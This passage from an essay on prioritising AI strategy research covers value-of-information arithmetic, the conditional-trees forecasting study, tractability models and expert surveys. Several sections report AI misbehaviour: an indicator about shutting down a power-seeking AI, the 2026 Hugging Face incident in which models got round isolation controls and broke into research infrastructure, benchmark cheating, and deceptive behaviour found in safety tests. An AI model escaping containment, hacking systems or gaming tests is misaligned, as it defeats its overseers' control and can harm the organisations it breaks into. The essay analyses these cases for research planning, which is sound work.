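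If she thinks the probability of "hard" is 0.4, continuing is worth 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 90 = 70 and slowing is worth 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 75 = 73, so she should slow given what she knows. If she could learn the truth first, she would slow in the hard case and continue in the easy one, for an average of 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 90 = 82. A perfect answer is therefore worth 82 − 73 = 9.

At a credence of 0.9, slowing is worth 70.5 and continuing only 45. Knowing the truth would raise the 70.5 to 72, so a perfect answer adds just 1.5, even though the stakes are the same as before. She would slow at either credence without the answer, so it helps her only if alignment is easy, in which case switching to "continue" gains her 15 points. The answer is worth less at the higher credence because she thinks alignment is only 10% likely to be easy, compared with 60% at the lower one.

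The answer is worth most, 10 points, at a credence of one third, where the two policies tie. It is therefore most valuable to the person most torn between the policies, who may not be the person most unsure about alignment. Someone with a credence of 0.5 is as unsure about alignment as possible, but a perfect answer is worth only 7.5 points to her.

Real studies can be wrong, so suppose a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether alignment is hard or easy. At a credence of 0.4, the adviser expects a result of "hard" 44% of the time (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2). That result would raise her credence to about 0.73, and she would slow, with an expected value of 71.4. A result of "easy" would lower her credence to about 0.14, and she would continue, with an expected value of 82.9. The average, weighted by the probability of each result, is 77.8, so the study adds 4.8, about half as much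 as a perfect answer would.

If her credence is 0.9, the same study is worth nothing, because even a report of "easy" would only lower it to about 0.69. That is far above one third, so she would still slow. A study would have to be right about 95% of the time before its result could change her policy. Someone with firm views can therefore decline to fund a fairly good study without being closed-minded.

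A good hedge also makes an answer less valuable. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that slowing helps and is choosing among the policies in the first section's table. If she can only slow down now or keep the present pace, learning whether slowing helps is worth 10 points to her. If she can also hedge by keeping the pace while building the ability to slow later, it is worth 5. A funder could reasonably pay for the hedge instead of the research.

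These values leave out the resources the research uses, including time, so the adviser should commission the 80% study only if those resources are worth less than 4.8 points to her. Someone who can't settle on a single credence will get a range of values from the formula.

### The conditional-trees study

Nobody can fill in a table of values for real AI policies with much confidence. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure something easier: how much the answer to a question would change a person's probability of human extinction. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Each of the 24 gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, by 2100.

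The interviewers then usually asked for events that were at least 10% likely and would raise that probability a lot, starting with events by about 2030 and moving on to later decades. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the best questions. A team of writers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions with detailed conditions.

Eight superforecasters, who on average put the chance of extinction at 0.25%, first spent about a minute on each question to narrow the list, then around 20 minutes on each remaining one. They ended up rating 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. For each, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Eleven experts, who on average put the chance of extinction at about 17%, each rated a few questions chosen at random.

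A question's score is the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that they can expect the answer to remove. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, write the expected reduction in a form that makes the score easy to compute:

score = [H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)] ÷ H(p)

Here p is the person's current probability of extinction, q is the probability of the event, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of extinction if the event happens and if it doesn't. H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, which equals 1 bit when a probability is 50% and falls to zero as the probability approaches 0% or 100%. Dividing by H(p) lets researchers compare people who start from very different estimates.

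The table lists the superforecasters' five top-scoring questions and the experts' highest-scoring one. The first two columns of figures are the superforecasters' averages.

| Event | Chance of the event | Extinction becomes how many times as likely | Score, superforecasters | Score, experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response barely lowers the risk of a repeat, by 2050 | 6% | 23 | 6.3% | not rated |
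| AI shuts large numbers of people out of voting, travel, their savings or similar, by 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power, by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts judge that small groups could soon make an extinction-level pathogen, by 2030 | 39% | 1.9 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
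| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | 34% | 0.8 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions scored nine times as high on average (p = .025). Among later questions they scored eleven times as high, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). Popular questions about language models playing chess, AI-made films and robot football scored 0.02% or less. The comparison is a little unfair, since people on forecasting platforms choose questions they find interesting and aren't looking for signs of extinction. Still, a question can attract hundreds of forecasters and have almost no bearing on the risk that many of them care about.

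The ranking at the top is much less reliable. One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, but would raise it to 10% if AI shut many people out of public life by 2030, which they thought had a 0.5% chance of happening. Half of this person's extinction risk therefore came from that unlikely outcome, which gave the question a score of 25%. The other seven forecasters' scores must have averaged about 0.5%. Three of them wouldn't have changed their extinction estimate, and one would have lowered it. The top-scoring question also ranks first because of one strong opinion. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no two questions differed significantly within either group.

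The filter may also have removed better questions than it kept. As a check, the researchers included a question they had picked at random from the bottom half of the list, on whether AI systems would buy goods by themselves, and it ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions. McCaslin and colleagues warn that people find conditional forecasts hard, and that nobody knows how accurate such forecasts are over decades. Many of the superforecasters' first answers were incoherent because they gave extinction together with the event a higher probability than extinction alone.

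The superforecasters' estimates also changed. When seven of them returned in early 2024 to judge combinations of events, their average probability of extinction was 0.94%, almost four times the earlier figure, because two of them had raised their estimates about fourfold. They may have done so because of news in the intervening months or because of the exercise itself.

The two groups disagreed most about alignment. The lack of an aligned AGI by 2070 was the experts' best indicator and nearly useless to the superforecasters, who may have reasoned that a world without aligned AGI would probably have no AGI at all. The superforecasters had argued with a worried camp in an earlier project at the institute, and *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two sides' cruxes were mostly different there too. But all the experts in the conditional-trees survey were worried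 and all the superforecasters were sceptical, so the study can't show whether expertise or worry explains the gap.

### What has happened to the indicators

In August 2024 the institute put its best indicators online for anyone to forecast, in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) and in matching markets on Manifold. It suspected that such technical questions would attract few people, and they did. By December 2025, Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* had five traders, who put the chance at 34%. In May 2026 the market on the study's central question, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, had two, which is too few to confirm or correct anything in the study.

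Events have been more informative. The Metaculus question about a power-seeking AI, *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, resolves "yes" if developers try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $5 million after it does any of several things, including hacking on its own or getting round their attempts to restrain it. In October 2024 the forecast was 70%, though from only 12 forecasters.

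The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to meet the condition about behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's models got round the controls that isolated them from the internet and also broke into parts of its own research infrastructure. The company mainly blames an internal model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, which almost certainly cost far more than $5 million. It is less clear whether OpenAI tried to "disable or destroy" the model or only to stop what it was doing. Nobody seems to have published a ruling.

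Another indicator, on deceptive AI, may already have come true on a technicality. Its short title mentions a "warning shot", and two of its three conditions require an incident, but the third requires only that a leading company publicly report deceptive behaviour by one of its best models. Safety tests like those on o1 might meet that condition, even though nobody was harmed. If so, forecasters who had a harmful accident in mind when they gave their conditional estimates should not change them much now.

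If the power-seeking question resolves "yes", the study's averages imply that the superforecasters should become 2.4 times as worried and the experts 1.4 times. The institute could ask them whether they did, and has suggested a survey of this kind for after 2030. It would be the first real test of whether they change their minds as they predicted.

Research on AI models gives some reason for doubt. Dai and colleagues asked eight language models to propose questions that would soon have an answer and would shift the odds in 293 Polymarket prediction markets. They measured how far prices moved when the answers came. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model averaged 0.016 bits, against 0.007 for moments picked at random. For a market that starts at 50%, that is roughly a move to 57% instead of 55%.

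In a different test, Reber and colleagues had models make the same forecast many times and noted the facts on which the runs disagreed. These facts overlapped with the cruxes the models had named in advance less than randomly shuffled lists would have. People may understand their own reasoning better than language models understand theirs, but the conditional-trees study relies on this ability without testing it.

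### Why a change of belief is not the same as a better decision

The conditional-trees score measures how much someone expects to learn from the answer to a question about whether extinction will happen, while the formula for perfect information measures how much they expect that answer to improve their decisions. A question can score high on one measure and low on the other.

The adviser described earlier has a credence of 0.9 that alignment is hard, and the study she could consult is right 80% of the time. If we apply the institute's method to "alignment is hard" instead of extinction, the study removes about 22% of her uncertainty, more than any question in the table. But it has no value for her decision, because she would slow down regardless of what it reported.

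A question can also matter for a decision without changing a forecast. In the first section's table, without the hedge, each policy gives humanity a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe in one case and 70% in the other. A forecaster who thinks governments are equally likely to choose either policy, whatever the truth, would put the chance of catastrophe at 17.5% whether slowing helps or backfires. Learning the truth would not change her forecast, so the question would score zero. But a government that had no idea which was true could raise humanity's chances from 82.5% to 95% by finding out.

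This second mismatch seems more worrying for AI strategy, because many questions in the field are about which policy works. A forecaster who expects governments to cope without a clear plan will find those questions uninformative, even though they may be the ones governments most need answered.

McCaslin and colleagues treat finding informative questions as the first step in a longer process, in which forecasters later estimate how much each policy would reduce the risk and what it would cost. They don't present their score as a measure of decision value. Metaculus tried to get closer to decisions in a workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Experts named the developments most likely to lead to each of four scenarios for 2030, to help identify the most useful actions. An easier improvement would be to ask everyone who gives a conditional forecast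 what they would do differently if the event happened. If the answer is "nothing", the question may still be worth watching, but it shouldn't be near the top of a research agenda.

### Whether a warning incident should raise or lower the estimated risk

The experts in the study thought extinction would be about 1.9 times as likely if AI shut many people out of public life by 2030. Will Aldred, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, was surprised that they were so confident the estimate should go up rather than down. An incident is evidence that AI is dangerous, which should raise the estimate, but it could also frighten companies and governments into taking the danger seriously, which should lower it. He added that the evidence is hard to interpret, because the most dangerous systems might be good at hiding that they are dangerous.

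An example with invented numbers shows how strong the reaction to an incident would have to be. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 20% risk of extinction, or fairly safe, with a 2% risk. A serious incident has a 60% chance of happening in the dangerous case and a 20% chance in the safe one. After an incident, the dangerous case is 75% likely, and the overall risk of extinction is 15.5% if nobody reacts. Without an incident, the overall risk is 8%. The reaction would have to cut the risk by almost half to make it lower than if no incident had happened.

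The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had rated each question, and that people might not react strongly to this kind of incident or might struggle to recover from it. It also reported that its adversarial collaboration had produced the opposite result. A worried group that overlapped substantially with these experts said that escalating incidents with many deaths or great damage would make them less worried, mostly for Aldred's reasons. So even people with similar views may give opposite answers about "warning shots" when the kind of incident isn't specified.

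The superforecasters' top-scoring question largely avoids this problem because its conditions include both an incident and a response that barely lowers the risk of a repeat. A stronger response would have made the incident reassuring. Meeting the conditions is therefore a clear signal, though it may come too late to be much use.

The disagreement is partly about what an estimate is for. A forecaster who sees an incident should count both effects, since she has learned something about AI and can expect people to react. A company deciding whether to publish details of an incident should count only the reaction. Publishing doesn't make its AI any more dangerous, so the company can't use the experts' 1.9 as a reason for secrecy. The study recorded correlations without examining which ones were causal.

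Responses to the Hugging Face attack have been mixed. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, a call in *TIME* for a ban on larger training runs, and a statement from OpenAI staff that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". But OpenAI later dissolved the Preparedness team that had monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The change might not weaken that work, but it doesn't seem like a sign of alarm.

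How much the attack should change anyone's estimate also depends on what they expected. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Hugging Face Incident* points out that models had cheated on benchmarks for years and had recently become excellent hackers, so in one sense the attack combined two things people already knew. The post still treats it as a real case of a misaligned AI going rogue. Anyone who fully expected such an attack shouldn't become more worried because it happened. They may well have learned more from the response to it, which was harder to predict.

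### Questions of value

All these measures assume that someone could learn the answer. It's clear enough that someone could for "Will revenue double?" and just about clear for "Is alignment hard?" It's much less clear for "Do future generations matter as much as people alive today?", which no panel could settle in 2030.

The conditional-trees score gives the wrong result for questions about what is valuable. How bad extinction would be has no effect on how likely it is. Every such question would therefore score about zero, including those that should decide which policy a government adopts.

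The formula for perfect information has a different problem, because U is supposed to measure how good the outcomes are, and that is what is in doubt. Suppose an adviser is evenly split between caring only about people alive today and caring about all future generations. If only people alive today matter, continuing is worth 60 and slowing 50. If all generations matter, continuing is worth 40 and slowing 70. Slowing has the higher average value, 60 compared with 50, and learning which view is right would be worth 5.

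If the figures for the present-day view are multiplied by ten, to 600 and 500, continuing is still better by a fifth on that view. But the average across the two views now favors continuing, 320 to 285, and the answer to the question is worth 15. Neither view specifies how to convert its units into the other's, so the adviser has to get a conversion rate from elsewhere, and that rate can change both her policy and the importance of the question.

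"Learning the answer" could mean several things. If moral questions have true answers that people can discover, it could mean discovering one, although nobody agrees on how to check whether an answer is true. It could also mean finding out what she would believe after much more reflection. That is at least a fact about her, but she might reach different views depending on which arguments she heard first, and she might not trust the person she would become.

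Often, though, part of a moral question is factual. Someone who believes that suffering matters wherever it occurs, but doesn't know whether an AI system can suffer, mainly needs facts about the system. The formula works normally for the factual part. It also works for questions about what other people value, which a government can answer with a survey, although a survey can't establish whether those people are right.

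If the same policy is best under every moral view the adviser takes seriously, learning which view is right won't change her decision, whatever the exchange rate. She can check this without a common scale by working out which policy is best under each view. If slowing down is best under all of them, she can choose it without settling the moral question. If the best policy depends on the view, she knows that the question matters to her decision, but not by how much.

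## Judging whether a question can be answered

Value of information measures how useful an answer would be, but not how much work it would take to get one. Tractability is how much progress people can expect from a given amount of extra work on a question. The question of how far Chinese AI companies lag behind American ones is fairly tractable, because analysts can compare their models as they come out. The question of what kind of society people should want once AI systems do most of the work is probably more important, but it's hard to say how a researcher should start on it.

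Neglectedness is how little work people have already put into a question. Someone who calls digital minds a promising topic might mean that the stakes are enormous, that six months of work would make some progress, or only that hardly anyone has worked on it.

### The three-factor formula

Effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, combines importance, tractability and neglectedness in one formula. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Karnofsky developed the idea around 2013 to help a grant-maker choose between causes. A quantitative version appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. For a research question, with hours of work as the resource, it becomes

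good done per extra hour = (good done ÷ % of question answered) × (% of question answered ÷ % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort ÷ extra hour)

Importance is the good done per percent of the question answered, tractability is the percent of the question answered per percent increase in effort, and neglectedness is the percent increase in effort per extra hour. When the three factors are multiplied, the shared terms cancel, which leaves good done per extra hour.

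Suppose a full answer is worth 1,000 points to a government. Researchers have spent 10,000 hours on the question, and they expect that doubling this effort would answer 5% of the question. Each 1% of the answer is worth 10 points, each 1% of extra effort answers 0.05% on average, and one more hour is a 0.01% increase, so that hour is worth 10 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.005 points. If importance and tractability were the same but researchers had spent only 100 hours so far, one more hour would be worth 0.5 points, a hundred times as much.

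80,000 Hours warns that people who use the factors informally can easily count one of them twice. A funder might rate a question higher because nobody has worked on it, then raise the rating again on the assumption that easy discoveries remain. Researchers may also have good reasons for avoiding a question, such as not knowing how to start. An extra hour of work is worth more on a neglected question only if returns diminish as more work is done. MacAskill and two colleagues later replaced neglectedness with a factor called leverage, which also covers problems where returns don't diminish.

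The formula treats a 5% chance of a full answer as equal to a guaranteed 5% of an answer, which can be badly wrong for strategy. For the adviser who was 90% sure that alignment is hard, a study that removed about 22% of her uncertainty was worth nothing, but a 22% chance of learning the truth for certain would have been worth 0.33 points.

### Questions of unknown difficulty

The formula requires a figure for tractability, which 80,000 Hours considers the hardest of the three to score because it means predicting the future. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who devised the quantitative version, proposed a way to estimate tractability when almost nothing is known about the problem. He points out that giving every child a laptop is hard, but people can work out roughly what it would take. Nobody can estimate, even to the nearest factor of ten, what it would take to write down a concrete description of human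 values.

His model assumes that a question has a fixed difficulty of D hours. Researchers get nothing until they have put in D hours, and then they have the complete answer. They don't know D. Suppose it is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between one hour and a million, so that 1 to 10 hours is as likely as 100,000 to a million. There are six orders of magnitude in that range, and the chance of success is the share of them that the work has covered:

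chance of an answer within z hours = log₁₀(z) ÷ 6

Doubling the effort from z to 2z hours therefore adds

[log₁₀(2z) − log₁₀(z)] ÷ 6 = log₁₀(2) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.30 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.05

The result doesn't depend on z, so every doubling adds about 5 percentage points to the chance of an answer, whether researchers go from one hour to two or from 400,000 to 800,000. Returns diminish because each doubling takes as much work as everything before it. The first thousand hours bring a 50% chance of an answer, and the remaining 50% takes another 999,000 hours. After 100 hours, one more hour adds about 0.07 percentage points, and after 10,000 hours it adds a hundredth of that.

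These are the chances before anyone starts. If researchers have worked for 1,000 hours without success, they can rule out the lower half of the range, and doubling their total hours has a 10% chance of working. After 100,000 hours, the next doubling has a 30% chance. The chance rises with failure because the estimate assumes that a million hours must be enough. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and makes the next doubling equally likely to succeed however long people have been failing. To estimate that likelihood, he suggests looking at problems people have solved in the past, though such a sample leaves out unsolved ones.

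Some questions may have no answer that anyone could find. A reply under the online copy of the Global Priorities Project's essay *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* recommends multiplying the value of the work by the probability that success is possible. If that probability is 50%, each doubling of the hours worked adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 5. Failure then becomes discouraging, as it should be, because it lowers the chance that the question is answerable. After 1,000 fruitless hours, that chance falls to a third, and the next doubling has only about a 3% chance of success.

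The assumption of equal odds also fails when people know something about how much work an answer will take. If a study needs 1,000 hours of routine interviews, the first 500 can't produce an answer. If a slow but certain method takes 100,000 hours, a lot of the probability belongs at that figure. Cotton-Barratt intends his model for cases where nobody would put more than about 30% probability on any one tenfold range of hours. The model also requires people to be able to recognise the answer when they have it, which is usually possible for researchers trying to prove a theorem but hard for people working on AI strategy.

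Failure is also ambiguous because an approach that fails may be a bad one or a good one that needed more time. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models someone who can spend resources thinking up new approaches and must divide her effort among those she has. She can't tell which approaches could work and which never will, or whether the problem is easy or hard. If she knew how hard the problem was, she would never return to an abandoned approach. Since she doesn't, her best plan is to alternate between trying new approaches and returning to old ones.

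Suppose, using invented numbers, that a problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each approach is equally likely to be good or bad. A year's work on a good approach succeeds 80% of the time if the problem is easy and 20% if it is hard, while a bad approach never succeeds. After one failed year, the chance that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 60%. A second failed year on the same approach raises it only to 61%, whereas a failed year on a different approach raises it to 69%. So a funder who wants to know how hard a problem is should pay for varied attempts. Researchers may not offer them if they behave like the entrepreneur elsewhere in Wu's paper, who has to share the rewards with an investor and sticks with each approach for too long.

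### Asking experts what is tractable

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Only 53 took part. Respondents scored the areas from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements. The importance statement was that solving an area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or costing the economy more than $10 billion. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25.

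The table shows the five areas with the highest scores, followed by those the experts considered important but not very tractable. The number of raters for each area is in brackets. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.3 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.2 |
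| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.2 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.7 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.1 |
| *Important but less tractable* | | | |
| Controlling access to model weights | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.1 |
| Securing the supply chain | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 13.7 |
| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.5 |
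| Stopping models from leaking or copying themselves | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 11.0 |
| Encrypting and storing weights safely | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 14.6 |
| Running models in isolated, tamper-proof environments | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 15.7 |
| Detecting altered models or poisoned data | 4.00 (4) | 3.00 (4) | 12.0 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.8 |
| Using weaker AI systems to train stronger ones step by step | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 12.9 |

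The survey's summary lists eight areas in the lower group, but its detailed table lists nine. The extra one is probably the last row, which doesn't fit the summary's description of all eight as either security engineering or attempts to understand models deeply. The summary calls these areas "not tractable" at $10 million over two years. This overstates the result, because only two areas averaged below the neutral score of 3. The experts mostly weren't sure the money would be enough. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that this work needs larger and longer programmes.

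The order at the top means very little, because only three people rated the importance of the leading area. All three gave it a 5, and one more rating of 3 would have dropped it to joint fourth. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to be ranked. Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both measures. That could be good news about AI safety research, or experts could just like their own fields. The researchers recruited mainly people who had published on the listed areas and encouraged them to rate only what they knew. The responses were anonymous, so nobody can check how much this favoured their own work. Different people also rated different areas, so a high score may simply come from generous raters.

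The wording also favours work such as building tests, where researchers can easily promise "measurable" progress within two years. Nine of the top fifteen areas involve evaluation, detection or monitoring. The tractability statement specifies a fixed sum instead of a percentage increase, so it partly measures neglectedness too. In a crowded field, $10 million might make little difference even if doubling the total budget would achieve a lot.

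The survey deliberately left out governance, so its results don't show whether a study of treaties would be a better use of $10 million than another set of hacking tests. Funders with a broad remit have to make comparisons like this.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* covers more of society but addresses a different question, which is how likely each of 24 risks is to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. It surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts typically revise their answers after seeing the rest of the group's. They estimated that 18 of the risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under present practice. With practical, cost-effective countermeasures, only five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment,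 and the centralisation of power.

This is evidence about how far people can reduce a risk, not how far researchers can answer a question. Governments could cut a risk with measures they already understand without anyone answering the question behind it. The experts put competition between AI developers among the five most severe risks, but it isn't among the five that stayed above 10% after countermeasures. They seem to think that governments and companies can do something about this competition, which is mildly encouraging for advocates of slowing down. But the result doesn't show that slowing down would be practical, or that it would work.

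*AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks work on AI security by importance and separately by cost-effectiveness, using scores from a workshop of 14 people in industry, government and civil society. Irregular, a company that helped write the agenda, reports in its summary, *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), that the cost-effective items are mostly basic tools the field still lacks, such as shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response procedures. The most important items tend to need governments, partnerships between AI companies and security organisations, or deep technical research, and many of them were also among the hardest to carry out.

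The two security rankings partly agree. The 2025 survey lists isolated computing environments among the important but less tractable areas, and Irregular gives wider use of the same technology as an example of the deep research that the most important items need. Importance and difficulty might go together because people have already done most of the important things that were easy. If so, a funder who multiplies importance by tractability and works down from the top will keep paying for useful tests and never fund the expensive security work. She could avoid this by keeping a separate budget for large projects.

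### Alignment, moral status and slowing down

Of these three questions, how hard alignment is may be the most tractable, because researchers can run experiments on it. For example, they can hide an aim in a model and ask others to find it. Fourteen experts in the 2025 survey rated such deliberately faulty models, known as model organisms, at 4.07 for importance and 3.86 for tractability. Getting models to reveal what they know scored 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability. It may be harder partly because the method has to work when people can't check the model's answer.

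Feedback from today's models only helps if the results carry over to far more capable ones. Cotton-Barratt warns that one part of a problem may contain nearly all of its difficulty, and for alignment that part could well be getting results to carry over. Wu's ambiguity also applies here. When a method fails, people can reasonably blame either the method, as an optimist would, or the problem itself, as a pessimist would. An optimist would find it harder to explain away the failure of many unrelated methods.

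The moral status of AI systems is a more conceptual question. Functionalists and their critics could agree on every measurement of an AI system and still disagree about whether it feels anything. No known experiment would settle this, so more effort mostly produces better arguments. People also haven't agreed on what a solution would look like, so a model of research progress based on people knowing when they have finished doesn't really apply.

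Suppose philosophers have already spent a million hours on what makes something conscious, and the answer could take up to a billion. If each doubling of the total hours is equally likely to bring the answer, another 1,000 hours would have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of finding it. A narrower question is whether a particular model has the kind of processing that one leading theory requires for consciousness. If researchers have spent 100 hours on that, and it could take up to a million, another 1,000 hours would have a 26% chance on the same assumption. These figures are invented, but they show why a sensible funder might prefer the narrow question, even though answering it would show only what follows if the theory is true.

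Conceptual disputes sometimes go away. Biologists once argued about whether living things contain a vital force, and largely stopped once chemistry could explain what the force was meant to explain. The dispute over consciousness might end the same way, but many philosophers doubt it, and a funder can't plan on it.

Whether to slow AI development is several questions, and some are easier to answer than others. Engineers can test methods for detecting hidden training runs, and historians can study how states behaved under earlier treaties for evidence of whether rivals would slow down too. Whether researchers could make good use of the extra time depends on how hard alignment is. How much risk of permanent tyranny people would accept to lower the risk of extinction is partly a matter of values. A single tractability score for the whole question would therefore mostly reflect which part the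 scorer had in mind.

### What people lose by splitting a question

Splitting a question into parts is still usually the right way to start. Barnard and Robertson's three questions about China are better research topics than "should we race?" because someone could find out that an answer is wrong. Splitting works especially well for finding a reason to reject a plan. If a treaty depends on catching hidden training runs, and engineers show that inspectors can't catch them, the treaty fails whatever the other answers are. A government should therefore begin with the parts that are easy to answer and could rule out the plan by themselves. Showing that a plan will work is much harder, because every part has to hold.

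But the parts may not be independent, in which case separate answers may not settle the decision. Suppose slowing down gains 40 points if researchers use the time well and rivals also slow down, but loses 15 points otherwise. One team finds a 50% chance that researchers would use the time well, and another finds a 50% chance that rivals would follow. If the two are unrelated, both happen 25% of the time, and slowing down loses 1.25 points on average. But a frightening discovery might both show researchers what to fix and persuade rivals to slow down. If the two always go together, both happen 50% of the time, and slowing down gains 12.5 points on average. So even if both teams are right, the government can't tell whether to slow down until someone studies how the two are connected.

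Splitting a topic into narrower questions also makes it look more tractable than it is. 80,000 Hours notes that carefully chosen narrow problems, such as malaria, tend to score better than broad ones, such as global health, and that people can exploit this by redefining a problem. An institute could break "should we slow down?" into twenty questions, answer the sixteen about chips, treaties and public opinion, and report that it was 80% finished. But most of the work may still remain if the other four include whether extra time would make AI any safer.

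Researchers have good reasons to prefer the sixteen, since they can finish them, publish the results and get another grant. The trade-off between tyranny and extinction is less attractive because it belongs to no single discipline, and the question of how the answers fit together may not be on anyone's list. A funder who pays for the separate studies should also pay someone to keep combining the results, starting while the researchers can still change what they measure.

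## Which questions can be left for later

A question that nobody can answer today may be easy in five years, and the answer may still come in time to be useful. People deciding what to study now therefore need to know when someone will have to act on the answer and how much other work will be done on the question before then, as well as how important and tractable it is.

In *Which questions can't we punt?* (2026), Lizka Vaintrob of Forethought, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar argue that strategy researchers should put off ("punt") many questions, even some that seem ultimately more important than the ones to study now. They expect AI to make the postponed questions much easier to answer before anyone has to act on the answers.

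### The argument for waiting

The first premise is that there are far more open questions about AI strategy than the few dozen people in the field can study, so anyone who takes up one question neglects others.

The second premise is that this shortage will end. At some point AI systems will do much of the research, and more people will pay attention to these questions as AI changes their lives. Later researchers will also be closer to the events. A lawyer who designs rules for superintelligent agents today has to guess what those agents will be like, but her successors may be able to study similar agents.

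The third premise is that this later work could make today's research orders of magnitude less valuable. If researchers put a hundred times as much work into a question before anyone needs the answer, a paper from 2026 will probably add little. The paper could still be valuable if it informs an earlier decision, or if it makes AI help with strategy arrive sooner or work better. Vaintrob and colleagues conclude that present work should mainly inform decisions that people can't postpone until that help arrives.

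They call the time before then the early period. It ends a month or two after humanity's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times its present level, to allow a little time for the new capacity to produce results. Their rough guess, which no calculation supports, is that this will take five years, with a range of perhaps 1.5 to 15. They published the argument in February 2026, so the early period would end around the start of 2031, but it could end as soon as August 2027 or as late as 2041.

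The marker measures capacity for strategy, which may not keep pace with AI's other abilities. If AI systems learn engineering long before they learn strategy, a lot could happen in the early period, including things people had hoped to leave for later. Vaintrob and colleagues assume that progress is fairly continuous, so that small changes usually come before large ones of the same kind. They expect the early period to end before superintelligence arrives, unless takeoff is very abrupt. Someone who expects a sudden jump from today's models to superintelligence should leave far fewer questions for later.

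The shortage is real, and the capacity for strategic research will very likely grow. But the conclusion holds only if the extra capacity arrives before the particular decision and someone uses it on the right question. Most of the criticism is about these two conditions.

Vaintrob and colleagues don't want everyone to follow their advice, and think there is also a place for people who carry out existing plans, think about whatever will matter most in the end, or follow their curiosity. They also recommend a low-effort first attempt at many of the questions people postpone, in case postponing them was a mistake. Forethought's earlier *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses when the more extreme strategy of waiting for aligned superintelligence works and when it doesn't.

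### The questions that can't wait

Vaintrob and colleagues sort the timely questions into five clusters. The first is about the early period: which abilities AI will gain and in what order, whether a handful of companies will dominate the industry, and which institutions will still matter. They think people can forecast single quantities reasonably well, but that such forecasts aren't enough to show where anyone could usefully intervene.

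The second cluster covers dangers that might arrive early. Arguments about power-seeking AI and AI-assisted coups often assume very advanced systems, so researchers need to find out how much of the danger comes before such systems exist. Questions about checks and balances, in particular, can't wait. If a constitution relies on officials to refuse unlawful orders, and a government replaces those officials with software that follows any order, the protection may be gone before anyone has studied the problem.

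The third is about looking ahead only as far as people can see with some confidence. Vaintrob and colleagues suggest studying the time between the end of the early period and the point at which the world economy has grown a hundredfold. Within that range, they most want to know which actions will be hard to reverse. They distrust plans that work backwards from the distant future, because such plans have to pass through several eras in which people will have options nobody can now imagine.

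The fourth cluster concerns what people can influence now. Companies and governments may be able to change the order in which AI transforms different activities, for example by speeding up tools that help people reason together so that they arrive before tools that help people deceive each other. Coordination tools could help countries keep a treaty but could also help conspirators, so someone has to work out which ones to encourage.

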